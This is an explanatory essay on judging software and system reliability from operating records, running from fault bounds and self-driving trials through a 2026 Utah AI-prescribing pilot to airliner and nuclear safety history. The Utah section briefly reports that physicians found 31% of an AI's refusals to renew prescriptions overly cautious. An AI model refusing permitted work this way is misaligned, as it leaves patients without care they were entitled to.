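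Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) explain in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* that the bound applies to an average. A single fault with the worst rate has a 37% chance of still being there. With 100 such faults, the result is more predictable, since about 37 would remain and the number would rarely exceed 47. If fault rates follow the log-normal pattern, Bishop and Bloomfield can also tighten the bound to a little over a third of N/(eT) for a typical large program.

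The bound and the power law give very different answers for the command and control system. If the program began with 200 faults, which is consistent with the test results, the bound would allow a mean time to failure of one million units after about 74 million units of testing. The power law requires 30 billion because it assumes an endless supply of ever rarer faults. By then it would predict more than 60,000 failures, each from a different fault. The first 130 failures are not enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

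### When repairs go wrong

Engineers often don't find the right cause of a failure on the first try. If a fault causes d failures on average before they correct it, the bound rises to Nd/(eT). In the example with 100 faults, five failures per fault would raise the bound from 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Defence analysts allow for imperfect repairs by estimating how much each repair reduces the rate of the failure it addresses. The National Research Council warns that these estimates are subjective, which limits how much to trust a claim that relies on them to make up a large shortfall in reliability.

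Repairs can also add faults. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced IBM's failures to their origins and found that engineers had introduced the cause of most of them while trying to fix something else. Most growth models either assume perfect repairs or smooth over temporary setbacks to show the long-term trend. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical systems, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

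By the worst-case argument, a fault introduced by a repair could add as much as 1/(es) to the expected failure rate s hours later, because it has had only those s hours to reveal itself. A thousand hours after the repair, that limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the limit for all 100 original faults together after a million hours. Even if only one repair in ten adds a fault, the latest repair could therefore contribute as much to the expected failure rate as all the original faults combined.

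As a system matures, its engineers repair faults that cause failures less and less often, but each repair may be just as likely to introduce a new fault. At some point a repair may do more harm than good. A customer who would encounter a fault once in 5,000 years may be better off without the fix, unless the failure would be catastrophic.

Changes in use can also undo reliability growth. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold and then move into the heat, where it may fail more often even though it has fewer faults. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, describes a commercial telephone switch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests that it may have moved from field trials to full service then. The worst-case bound should hold through short-term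 fluctuations in use, but after a major change it no longer holds until the system has run long enough under the new conditions.

### Credit for the old version

After a repair, developers want to keep counting the hours that the system ran before it. The bound justifies this for the original faults, which had all those hours to appear, but not for a fault that the repair introduced.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much an old system's record can support claims about its replacement in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the most pessimistic estimate consistent with that belief is about one failure in 100 demands, because the remaining 1% of doubt allows for a system that fails every time. An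 assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse can assume only that it is as good as the old one, even if engineers intended the change to improve it.

A few successful tests would rule out a system that always fails, so the assessor soon has more reason to trust the new system. But that evidence comes from the new system's own record, which is a good reason to restart the count of operating hours after a change unless someone can justify keeping the old hours.

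### The case against fly-fix-fly

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has argued against relying on this process. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object to developers who test a vehicle on the road, fix each problem they find, and treat the fixes as proof of safety. On that reasoning, no number of failures would count against the vehicle, as long as someone could explain each one away as fixed or impossible to reproduce.

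For the argument to work, developers would have to show that they had found and fixed the root cause of nearly every failure, which is especially hard if the fix is to retrain a machine-learning component. They would also need evidence that the fixes had added no faults. Finally, they would have to show that testing had already revealed most kinds of failure that the vehicles would meet in service. Koopman and colleagues think this last claim is probably false, because they expect a large share of the risk on the road to come from a vast number of individually rare causes, a pattern known as a heavy tail.

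Two systems could each fail once in 1,000 hours, one because it has ten faults that each cause a failure every 10,000 hours, and the other because it has ten million faults that each cause a failure every ten billion hours. Ten perfect repairs would remove every fault from the first system but lower the second's failure rate by only one part in a million. The N/(eT) bound still holds for the second system, but N is so large that the bound is useless.

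Rare causes can also affect many vehicles at once. Koopman and colleagues mention blizzards, leap seconds and pedestrians in Halloween costumes. Developers who rely on repair usually expect a new fault to cause few losses before they fix it. But if a whole fleet meets the same unusual situation on the same evening, it could have many accidents before anyone diagnoses the first.

These objections are strong when fly-fix-fly is the only argument for safety, but weaker when it is used on a system that other methods have already made very good. Koopman and colleagues themselves write that the approach works best for a rigorously engineered system that is "nearly perfect to begin with" and whose fixes don't substantially change the design.

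The bound helps to explain why. Only dangerous faults matter for safety, and Bishop and Bloomfield report that these made up 3% to 10% of all faults in some safety-related systems. A program with ten remaining faults might therefore average less than one dangerous fault. If careful engineering leaves a single dangerous fault in one program out of ten, and none in the others, a new program has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously. In *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, Rushby reasons similarly about airliners. He argues that if assessors can justify more than 90% confidence that a system has no faults, flight tests can support its first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying.

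That initial confidence can't come from fly-fix-fly. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that it is hard to be confident in an estimate of the number of faults, particularly when the estimate is below one. So the method is more reliable the more designers have demonstrated about the system's safety before use.

### What each fault costs

In all these models, engineers learn of a fault only when it causes a failure. The command and control program had to fail 130 times before its mean time to failure reached 1,054. On a test bench, those failures took up time and money. If one in ten had killed someone, the same improvement would have required 13 fatal accidents.

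Developers can find some faults in simulation, where failures do no harm. But Koopman and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which situations to simulate, and that running the same tests until the system passes removes only the faults those tests can find. For situations nobody thought of, they suggest watching vehicles in service closely and responding to near misses before a similar event causes a loss. This works only for faults that produce a warning sign before an accident. Any other fault that escapes analysis and testing will cause at least one accident before engineers know about it.

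## Widening use in steps as the record grows

A fault that gives no warning does less harm if only a few units are in use when it first causes an accident. Developers therefore often begin with a small trial, justify it with modest evidence, and expand it while the record stays clean. This is a compromise between proving safety before any use and releasing without limits. It is hard to judge by intuition how large the next step should be, because a thousand kilometres without an accident might justify a hundred more or a hundred thousand more.

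In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show how to calculate how much longer a self-driving vehicle can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a limit chosen in advance. They don't try to prove that the vehicle meets its safety target for life.

### The confidence horizon

The calculation starts from a single belief, the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. An assessor has to justify P with evidence from before the trial, such as verification and testing. If the system does have dangerous faults, the assessor makes no claim about how often they cause failures, and the method assumes whatever would make the forecast worst. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. It grew out of work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*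 (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from the view that hardly anyone can be certain of a safety claim.

Suppose a faulty system would have had probability s of getting through the record so far without a mishap. After a clean record, the probability that the system is faulty falls from 1 − P to

(1 − P)s / (P + (1 − P)s)

If future use is k times as long as past use, a faulty system has a mishap during it with probability 1 − sᵏ. Multiplying the two gives the risk of the next step:

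(1 − P)s(1 − sᵏ) / (P + (1 − P)s)

As with the worst-case bound for undiscovered faults, the worst value of s lies between the extremes.

An assessor who is 92% sure that a vehicle has no dangerous faults, and who has seen it complete 1,000 trips without failure, can be 95% confident that the next 5,000 will be too. The worst case for those 5,000 trips is a vehicle that fails about once in 2,800 trips. Such a vehicle would have had a 70% chance of completing the first 1,000 without failure and has an 83% chance of failing at least once in the next 5,000. In this case, the clean record lowers the probability that the vehicle is faulty from 8% to 5.7%, so the risk of a failure in the next 5,000 trips is just under 5%.

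Bishop and colleagues call this amount of future use the confidence horizon. For a given P and level of confidence, it is a fixed multiple, k, of past use. The table below applies their results to a record of 1,000 clean trips.

| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further trips covered with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |
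| 93% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 100,000 |

In the top rows, the assessor's confidence comes mostly from the record. An assessor who at first gave the vehicle only even odds of being sound can be 95% confident about the next 200 trips. In the bottom row, the assessor was already 95% confident before the first trip and has learned almost nothing from the record.

The prior belief matters a great deal even in the middle of the table. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior belief, 1,000 clean trips give only a one-in-six chance that the next 5,000 will also be clean.

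Before the first trip there is no past use to multiply, so the horizon is zero and the trial must start on prior belief alone. If that belief is 92% and is justified, the chance that the vehicle ever has a mishap caused by its design is at most 8%, however long it runs. Expanding in steps doesn't lower that lifetime figure unless somebody stops. But it means fewer vehicles are on the road if a mishap comes early, and it gives the people in charge repeated chances to stop.

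### Growth shortens the horizon

Regulators usually give permission for a period of months or years, not for a number of trips. If the fleet stays the same size, k applies to time as well as to trips. With k = 5, two clean months support the next ten months, and five clean years support the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life.

A growing fleet gets through its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use rises with the square of the time elapsed. To reach k + 1 times the use so far, the elapsed time has to grow by a factor of √(k + 1), so after a time t the horizon is

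(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5 this is about 1.45t, so a clean year supports roughly another year and a half instead of five years. The production rate makes no difference as long as it stays constant.

A jump in production shortens the horizon suddenly. After five years of steady growth with k = 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then opens a second, identical factory, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. If production instead rises fourfold, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes three more clean years to recover. If the company announces the increase in advance, the horizon starts to shrink earlier, as soon as it extends past the date of the change.

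The drop is largest at the end of a pilot. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years at a restricted site such as a mine, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. That record would support the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the manufacturer then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the horizon above 15 months. A regulator who thinks ten months is too little time to notice a problem and act on it could require the slower schedule.

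Exponential growth is harder still. If a fleet doubles every d months, its total use soon doubles every d months too, and the horizon settles at

d × log₂(k + 1)

With k = 5, this is about 2.6 doublings. A fleet that doubles every three months therefore has a horizon of at most about eight months, whether its clean record covers one year or ten. To keep a one-year horizon, the fleet would have to take more than four and a half months to double.

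### What the method cannot absorb

Few complex systems have a substantial chance of containing no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think such a chance is plausible for vehicles in mines and factories, where a simple monitor can brake for any obstacle. They don't expect it for cars sold to the public for use on any road, because dangerous traffic situations are too complicated for a simple monitor to detect and resolve.

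For those cars, they suggest starting from a belief that the accident rate is below a very low limit. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the test period will have no accidents. This gives k = 3. One car can run in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. By then the cars have run for 13 vehicle-months, which supports 39 more, or 4.3 months for a fleet of nine.

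This works only while the fleet is small. At 10,000 kilometres a month for each car, 100 vehicle-months add up to a million kilometres, and an accident rate right at the limit would add a risk of only 1%. With much more driving, that added risk is too large to ignore. The worst-case assumption also becomes absurd, since an assessor who starts from a limit of one failure in 1,000 trips would still assume that rate after a billion clean trips. To go further, developers need other evidence that lowers the limit, such as simulation results or proofs about parts of the software.

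A single mishap destroys the confidence, because it disproves the belief that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very bad sign. Later it is less reasonable, because a car that exactly meets the target still has about a 10% chance of an accident within ten million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. At that stage the method can't distinguish a good car that was unlucky from a bad one, and ordinary statistics can do so only after many more accidents.

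Like the 3/n rule, the method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Developers of self-driving cars update their software often, but they can keep the old record if they show that each update made the car no less safe. This is hard to show for machine-learning systems. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to such a system might make its failure rate go up and down with no lasting improvement. A small trial is also a poor sample of later use, because one test car can't cover every region where a fleet will drive.

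### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman criticises this approach as well as fly-fix-fly. He argues that a developer who expands a road test because it has gone well so far exposes other road users to undue risk, even if the developer started out believing that the vehicle was probably perfect. He sees the same problem in phased releases of software updates. He proposes that developers base each expansion on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough, rather than on the miles a vehicle has driven without a crash.

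The people most exposed are those who share the road with the first vehicles, because there is no operating record yet to support the developer's belief that the vehicles are safe. If that belief is too optimistic, every later decision to widen use will underestimate the risk too. Suppose an assessor claims 92% confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%. After a clean trial, the assessor would estimate a 5% risk from using the vehicle for five times as long, when the evidence allows for a risk of up to 35%.

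The argument for expanding use in steps is that it keeps the risk within a chosen limit. Strigini (2023) presented the scheme to a workshop as a way to manage risk across a fleet, since each expansion has to stay within what the record already supports. Requiring full assessment before use also carries risk. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out that such assessments may be wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where they were badly wrong.

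Koopman is right about the first step, because a horizon of zero means that clean miles can't justify starting. The developer needs a safety case to justify P, so Koopman's alternative is compatible with the confidence horizon. A regulator could require a safety case before the first trip and limit growth afterwards. It would also help if mishaps included any event that could have led to an accident, such as a car breaking a rule about safe distance. A near miss would then be enough to stop the expansion, possibly before anyone was hurt. Bishop and colleagues would generally prefer this broader definition, though they note that logs may record only serious accidents.

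### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a staged trial of Nolla Health's AI system for prescribing acne medicine. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved the system with three stages of physician review. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, for adults whose acne is not severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

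By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would show that it is below about 0.6%. But if an error is any prescription that a physician would not have written, a run without errors is unlikely. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96% agreement, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%.

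Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%. Because the rules allow some disagreement, the figures of 3% and 0.6% are most useful as limits on the rate of serious adverse events, for which the rules do require a clean record.

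Even there, the first 100 patients provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches those patients, so the patients' health is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The physicians' verdicts on each recommendation are better evidence about the AI alone, but they can't reveal every mistake, particularly if the reviewer sees only what the AI has collected. In an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the physicians judged from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had left out an important symptom, the AI and both physicians could have made the same mistake.

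In the third stage, the number of patients will grow faster than the evidence, because only a sample of prescriptions will be reviewed. According to ABC News, the sample will be 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician. If 5,000 patients passed through that stage and the 500 sampled prescriptions contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.6%, the same as for 500 patients with full review.

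A clean record of 500 patients would justify a moderate expansion of the same service. An assessor who had been 92% sure that the system would never cause a serious adverse event could be 95% confident that it would cause none in the next 2,500 patients. An assessor who had been 50% sure could have the same confidence about only the next 100. The record alone would not justify open-ended use, because a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 serious adverse events among 50,000 patients. The main reason to expect far fewer is what doctors already know about topical acne drugs. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser also says that it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The pilot's first two stages cover far fewer cases and are mainly useful for checking whether live patients resemble the test cases.

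The record would also provide little evidence about a different service. The adviser hopes to lower the minimum age to 13, and the company is exploring birth control, which carries different risks. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company and the state must sign any change to the trial's methods and safety protocol, so officials can ask how much of the old record still applies. The same question arises when a company adjusts the AI. Physicians in the Doctronic pilot considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. The tuned system would be less cautious than the one the physicians had reviewed, so Doctronic could not assume it was at least as safe.

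## Airliners: what a large fleet makes possible

A trial with 500 patients would almost certainly miss a fault that harms one user in ten million. But airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so if every aircraft had a fault that caused one accident per ten million flights, there would be about four accidents a year. If only one type of aircraft had the fault, and that type made a tenth of the flights, there would still be an accident about every two and a half years.

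IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, down from 1.42 in 2024. Eight of them were fatal, one more than the year before, and 394 people on board died. Numbers this small vary a lot from year to year, so five-year averages are more informative. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. The rate fell by more than a third, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the later figure is based on only about 31 fatal accidents.

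Aircraft design explains only part of this record; maintenance, training and airports also matter. Most airlines buy their jets from the same few manufacturers, yet jets flown by African airlines averaged 5.37 accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with 0.14 for North Asian airlines.

### From event to repair

Flying more makes aircraft safer only if somebody learns of each problem and fixes it. Airlines and manufacturers must tell the regulator about certain events, such as an engine shutting down in flight. Pilots and mechanics can also report problems confidentially, including their own mistakes. In the United States they send these reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. Many airlines also analyse recorded flight data, which can reveal a pattern of unusually fast or steep approaches that no pilot thought worth reporting.

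The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. The manufacturer works out a repair and sends instructions to the airlines that fly that type of aircraft. If the regulator decides the aircraft is unsafe without the repair, it issues an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey to keep the aircraft flying. One accident can therefore lead to repairs on thousands of aircraft.

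Airlines learn little from another airline's accident if no report is completed, although the accident still counts in the statistics. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the accident reports required under the treaty for 2019 to 2023. The share was 81% in Russia and its neighbours and 19% in Africa.

### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

The rules for twin-engine airliners on long flights are the clearest example of a regulator granting permission based on operating experience. If one engine fails over an ocean, the aircraft may have to fly for hours on the other. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore kept these aircraft within an hour's flying time of an airport unless it made an exception. It allowed exceptions of up to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, when airlines wanted to cross the Atlantic, and 180 minutes in 1988 (FAA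 2007). Airlines call such flights ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

The current design rules, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, offer manufacturers three routes to approval. The first, based on service experience, requires aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine to have logged at least 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. Their rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over 12 months, must also be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants. The last column of the table assumes that the fleet logged exactly 250,000 engine-hours in those 12 months.

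| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns allowed in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2 |

Manufacturers must also list every shutdown and every loss of thrust control. If the fleet's shutdown rate is above 0.02, they must find the causes where they can and show that their corrections work. A manufacturer with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get approval for 120 minutes only if it lists corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

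A large fleet builds up this record quickly. Thirty-four twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day log 250,000 engine-hours in a year, while a single aircraft would take 34 years. A large fleet also makes the shutdown rate more meaningful. In an example from the FAA, a fleet of 100 aircraft can have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 hours. A fleet of ten exceeds that limit after one shutdown and stays above it for a year, until the shutdown drops out of the average. The FAA therefore says it won't withdraw an airline's permission because of a high rate alone.

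Before ETOPS began in 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the lowest engine shutdown rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance, which manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets under the limit. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but a manufacturer whose shutdown rate rose risked losing the right to sell aircraft for ocean routes.

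### The chance of losing both engines

At the limit for 180 minutes, an engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours. The two engines together run for 16 hours on an eight-hour flight, so the chance that one of them shuts down is 16 in 50,000. The crew may then have to fly for three hours on the other engine, which has a 3 in 50,000 chance of shutting down in that time. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is

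(16/50,000) × (3/50,000) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

or about one flight in 52 million.

Nobody could have measured that figure before giving approval. For a twin-engine aircraft, 250,000 engine-hours amount to about 15,600 eight-hour flights. If no aircraft lost both engines on any of them, the 3/n rule would show only that the chance of losing both on a given flight was below about one in 5,200. The calculated figure is 10,000 times lower because it rests on the assumption that the engines fail independently. Engineers use service experience to measure the rate of single shutdowns, which happen often enough to count and which passengers survive, and then infer the rate of double failures from it.

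The inference can fail if a single cause can stop both engines. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has such a cause. The chance of losing both engines on a flight rises to about one in three million, 17 times what it would be if failures were independent. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one shutdown in 1,000 has a shared cause, a fleet would need 3,000 shutdowns without a double failure. At the permitted shutdown rate, that would take 150 million engine-hours, or about two centuries of flying by 100 aircraft.

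Fuel is one such shared cause. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner in North America ran out of fuel because it had taken off with too little. In 2001 another lost its fuel over the Atlantic through a leak the crew did not know about. Both landed safely without engine power, and the FAA wrote that "we were extremely lucky". Nobody could have foreseen either event by counting shutdowns of single engines. The FAA responded by requiring an alert that sounds while there is still enough fuel to divert. It also limits maintenance on both engines during the same visit, since a mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

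European regulators disagreed with the FAA about how low the shutdown rate should be on the longest flights. The Joint Aviation Authorities, which then coordinated European rules, set a limit that fell gradually with diversion length, from 0.014 at three hours to 0.01 at ten. This follows from the formula, because a longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail. The FAA preferred a fixed limit of 0.01 for all diversions beyond three hours, arguing that independent failures would then be so rare that other risks mattered more. Its argument is stronger if any failures have shared causes, because halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk from independent failures to a quarter but only halves the risk from shared causes.

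### Approving the Boeing 777 without a service record

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on ocean routes from its first day in service, when it would have no record. In place of a record, FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) required Boeing to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that an aircraft survive an engine shutdown. Boeing also had to show that it had removed the causes of shutdowns and diversions on its previous aircraft.

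Next, Boeing had to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and then fly a complete aircraft 1,000 times as an airline would, with a heavily used engine on some of those flights. The problems that appeared in flight had to be similar in kind and frequency to those on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes. Before approval, Boeing had to fix any that could affect the safety of long flights, and afterwards it had to report new ones promptly.

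These tests were far too short to measure the shutdown rate. Even if each of the 1,000 flights had lasted four hours without a shutdown, the FAA could have been 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.38 per 1,000 engine-hours, nearly 20 times the limit. The FAA conceded that testing gave no statistical proof. It argued instead that most early unreliability comes from basic design or manufacturing faults, which thorough testing can find. On aircraft it had already assessed for ETOPS, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 flights.

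That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a test of a single engine might not reveal a problem that appeared within 3,000 flights on one engine out of hundreds.

Two commenters on the FAA's plan opposed granting 180-minute approval before an aircraft had any service experience. One suggested 120 minutes at first, and 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours for an engine derived from an earlier model or 50,000 for one with new technology. A third commenter objected that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes from the start. The FAA replied that the Airbus A320 had been. Its shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours four months after it entered service and took another year to fall to 0.02, but it had only two shutdowns in its first two years. The early rate was high because the fleet had flown only about 7,000 engine-hours, so a single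 shutdown raised it sharply. That was also too few hours to establish that the engine was reliable.

In 1995 the FAA approved the 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. European regulators at first allowed only 120 minutes, so that airlines would gain a year of experience before flying further. The FAA did not name its critics in its notice, but their objections are good reasons for such a delay.

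The present rules keep this early route, but also let a manufacturer replace the long programme of demonstration flights with a shorter flight test once the fleet has logged 15,000 engine-hours, as long as it meets the other early requirements. An engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the 180-minute limit would average only 0.3 shutdowns in that time. Those hours can therefore reveal a bad engine, but they are too few to confirm that an engine meets the limit.

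### Whether certification rests on earlier aircraft

No test can demonstrate the reliability that regulators demand of a new airliner, yet most airliners have turned out about as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that the official tests and calculations can't explain this success. He thinks regulators really rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They know how often those aircraft failed, check that the new design differs only modestly, and expect it to perform about as well.

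In Downer's account, relying on operating experience works for airliners because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also investigate failures to find details that tests missed. His example is the loss of two de Havilland Comets in the 1950s, which revealed that stress was cracking the corners of their windows. Such lessons are often so specific that they help only if the next aircraft resembles the last one. He contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, of which there were only about 400 in 2011, in many different designs.

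The 777 partly supports him. It had no service record of its own, but Boeing had to correct the known faults of earlier aircraft, and the FAA used the histories of those aircraft to decide how long the engine test should be.

But certification also contributes to safety in ways that no earlier operating record could. Its rules require an airliner to keep flying safely after any single engine failure, so airlines can count shutdowns, investigate them and learn from them. Without that requirement, a fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours might have had five crashes. The requirement to prevent shutdowns also changed the design of the 777 before any airline had flown it.

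In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls analysis and oversight "undoubtedly vital", but thinks they stop being enough well before an aircraft is as reliable as passengers expect. The door plug in the title was a panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, apparently because workers had left out bolts. Downer considers leaving out the bolts the kind of simple error that rules and inspections should catch.

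A harder problem for his account is deciding when a new aircraft is similar enough to an old one for the old one's record to apply. In 1994 the FAA said that the industry had never agreed on how to distinguish a new engine from a derivative one. Without a standard, people can too easily label a design stable or radical according to whether it has proved safe.

### Concorde

Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, which cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and unusual landing gear. It entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident until July 2000, when one crashed after taking off from Paris, killing 113 people.

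Downer estimates that Concordes made about 50,000 flights in total, which looks too low. In an article from about 1996, Doyle reported that British Airways' longest-serving Concorde had made 6,800 flights and its youngest slightly fewer than 4,000. The airline had seven Concordes. A forum thread, *Concord Crash into Paris Hotel while taking off*, includes Air France figures reposted by AlphaSigOU (2000) that add up to about 29,700 landings by February 1998. With later flights included, the two airlines' Concordes had probably made about 80,000 flights by the time of the Paris crash in 2000. Downer compares his total with 232 million flights by Boeing 737s over the same period. Even if the true 737 figure was half that, it was still more than 1,000 times Concorde's.

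One fatal accident in 80,000 flights is a very poor rate for a jet airliner, but a single accident is weak evidence. An aircraft that averages one fatal accident per million flights would still have about an 8% chance of at least one accident in 80,000 flights. The crash makes it likely, but does not prove, that Concorde was less safe than ordinary airliners. The 24 years before the crash proved even less, because by the 3/n rule, 80,000 flights without a fatal accident show only that the rate is below about one in 27,000.

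Concorde's earlier tyre failures had also been warnings. FAA's *Air France Flight 4590, F-BTSC* counts 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, about one for every 1,400 flights, and in six of them something penetrated a fuel tank. In one of the worst, in Washington in 1979, two tyres failed during take-off and debris punctured a tank, but the crew landed safely 24 minutes later, according to *Incident to the Concorde registered F-BVFC operated by Air France*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). Regulators ordered improvements to the tyres and wheels in the early 1980s, and investigators later judged that these had worked.

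In the 2000 Concorde accident, a tyre burst after running over a strip of metal that had fallen from another aircraft, and a large piece of rubber hit a full fuel tank. The impact pushed the fuel against another part of the tank and tore it open from the inside, which had never happened before in civil aviation. The leaking fuel caught fire, and both engines on the left wing lost thrust at almost the same moment. BEA's *Concorde Accident Report* (2022) concludes that the second engine had taken in hot gases and that the first may have done so too. Tyre debris had reduced thrust during take-off in six earlier cases, but no engine had lost more than 14%. The crews survived those events, which did not show how much worse a burst tyre could be.

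BEA (2022) described service experience with Concorde as "particularly limited" because there were so few aircraft and they flew so little. A larger fleet would probably have had its first such accident sooner, and the repair would then have protected far more flights. After Concorde's accident, the authorities suspended its airworthiness certificates until engineers had modified the aircraft, and the airlines retired it in 2003.

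### The 737 MAX

Concorde was obviously a new aircraft, but Boeing presented the 737 MAX as the latest version of one that airlines had flown since the 1960s, and the FAA approved it as a change to the existing design. However, the MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor.

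In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly on two aircraft. Both crashed, and 346 people died. Decades of flights by earlier 737s had provided good evidence about the parts the MAX shared with them, but none about this software, which those aircraft didn't have.

Downer says this was possible because regulators can insist on more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can't define exactly what a light modification is. The manufacturer also has a strong financial interest in how a change is classified. Downer attributes the two crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. That also supports certification, since engineers did not need millions of flights to ask what would happen if one sensor failed.

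Reporting also failed to get the problem fixed in time. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same problem on another flight. That crew switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely, but their written report left out important details, and mechanics did not fix the fault. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual while Boeing worked on a software repair. The repair was not ready when the second aircraft crashed more than four months later, and regulators grounded the fleet only after that crash.

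## Nuclear power: learning from events short of an accident

The flight on which a crew safely landed the faulty 737 MAX was a precursor to the next day's crash. Airlines learn from both precursors and accidents, but nuclear operators have to rely almost entirely on precursors, because the world has only a few hundred power reactors and nobody would accept a series of core melts, in which the fuel overheats and melts, as a way to learn what causes them.

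### The warnings before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The gauge that operators used to judge how much water was in the system showed a high level, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water towards it. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

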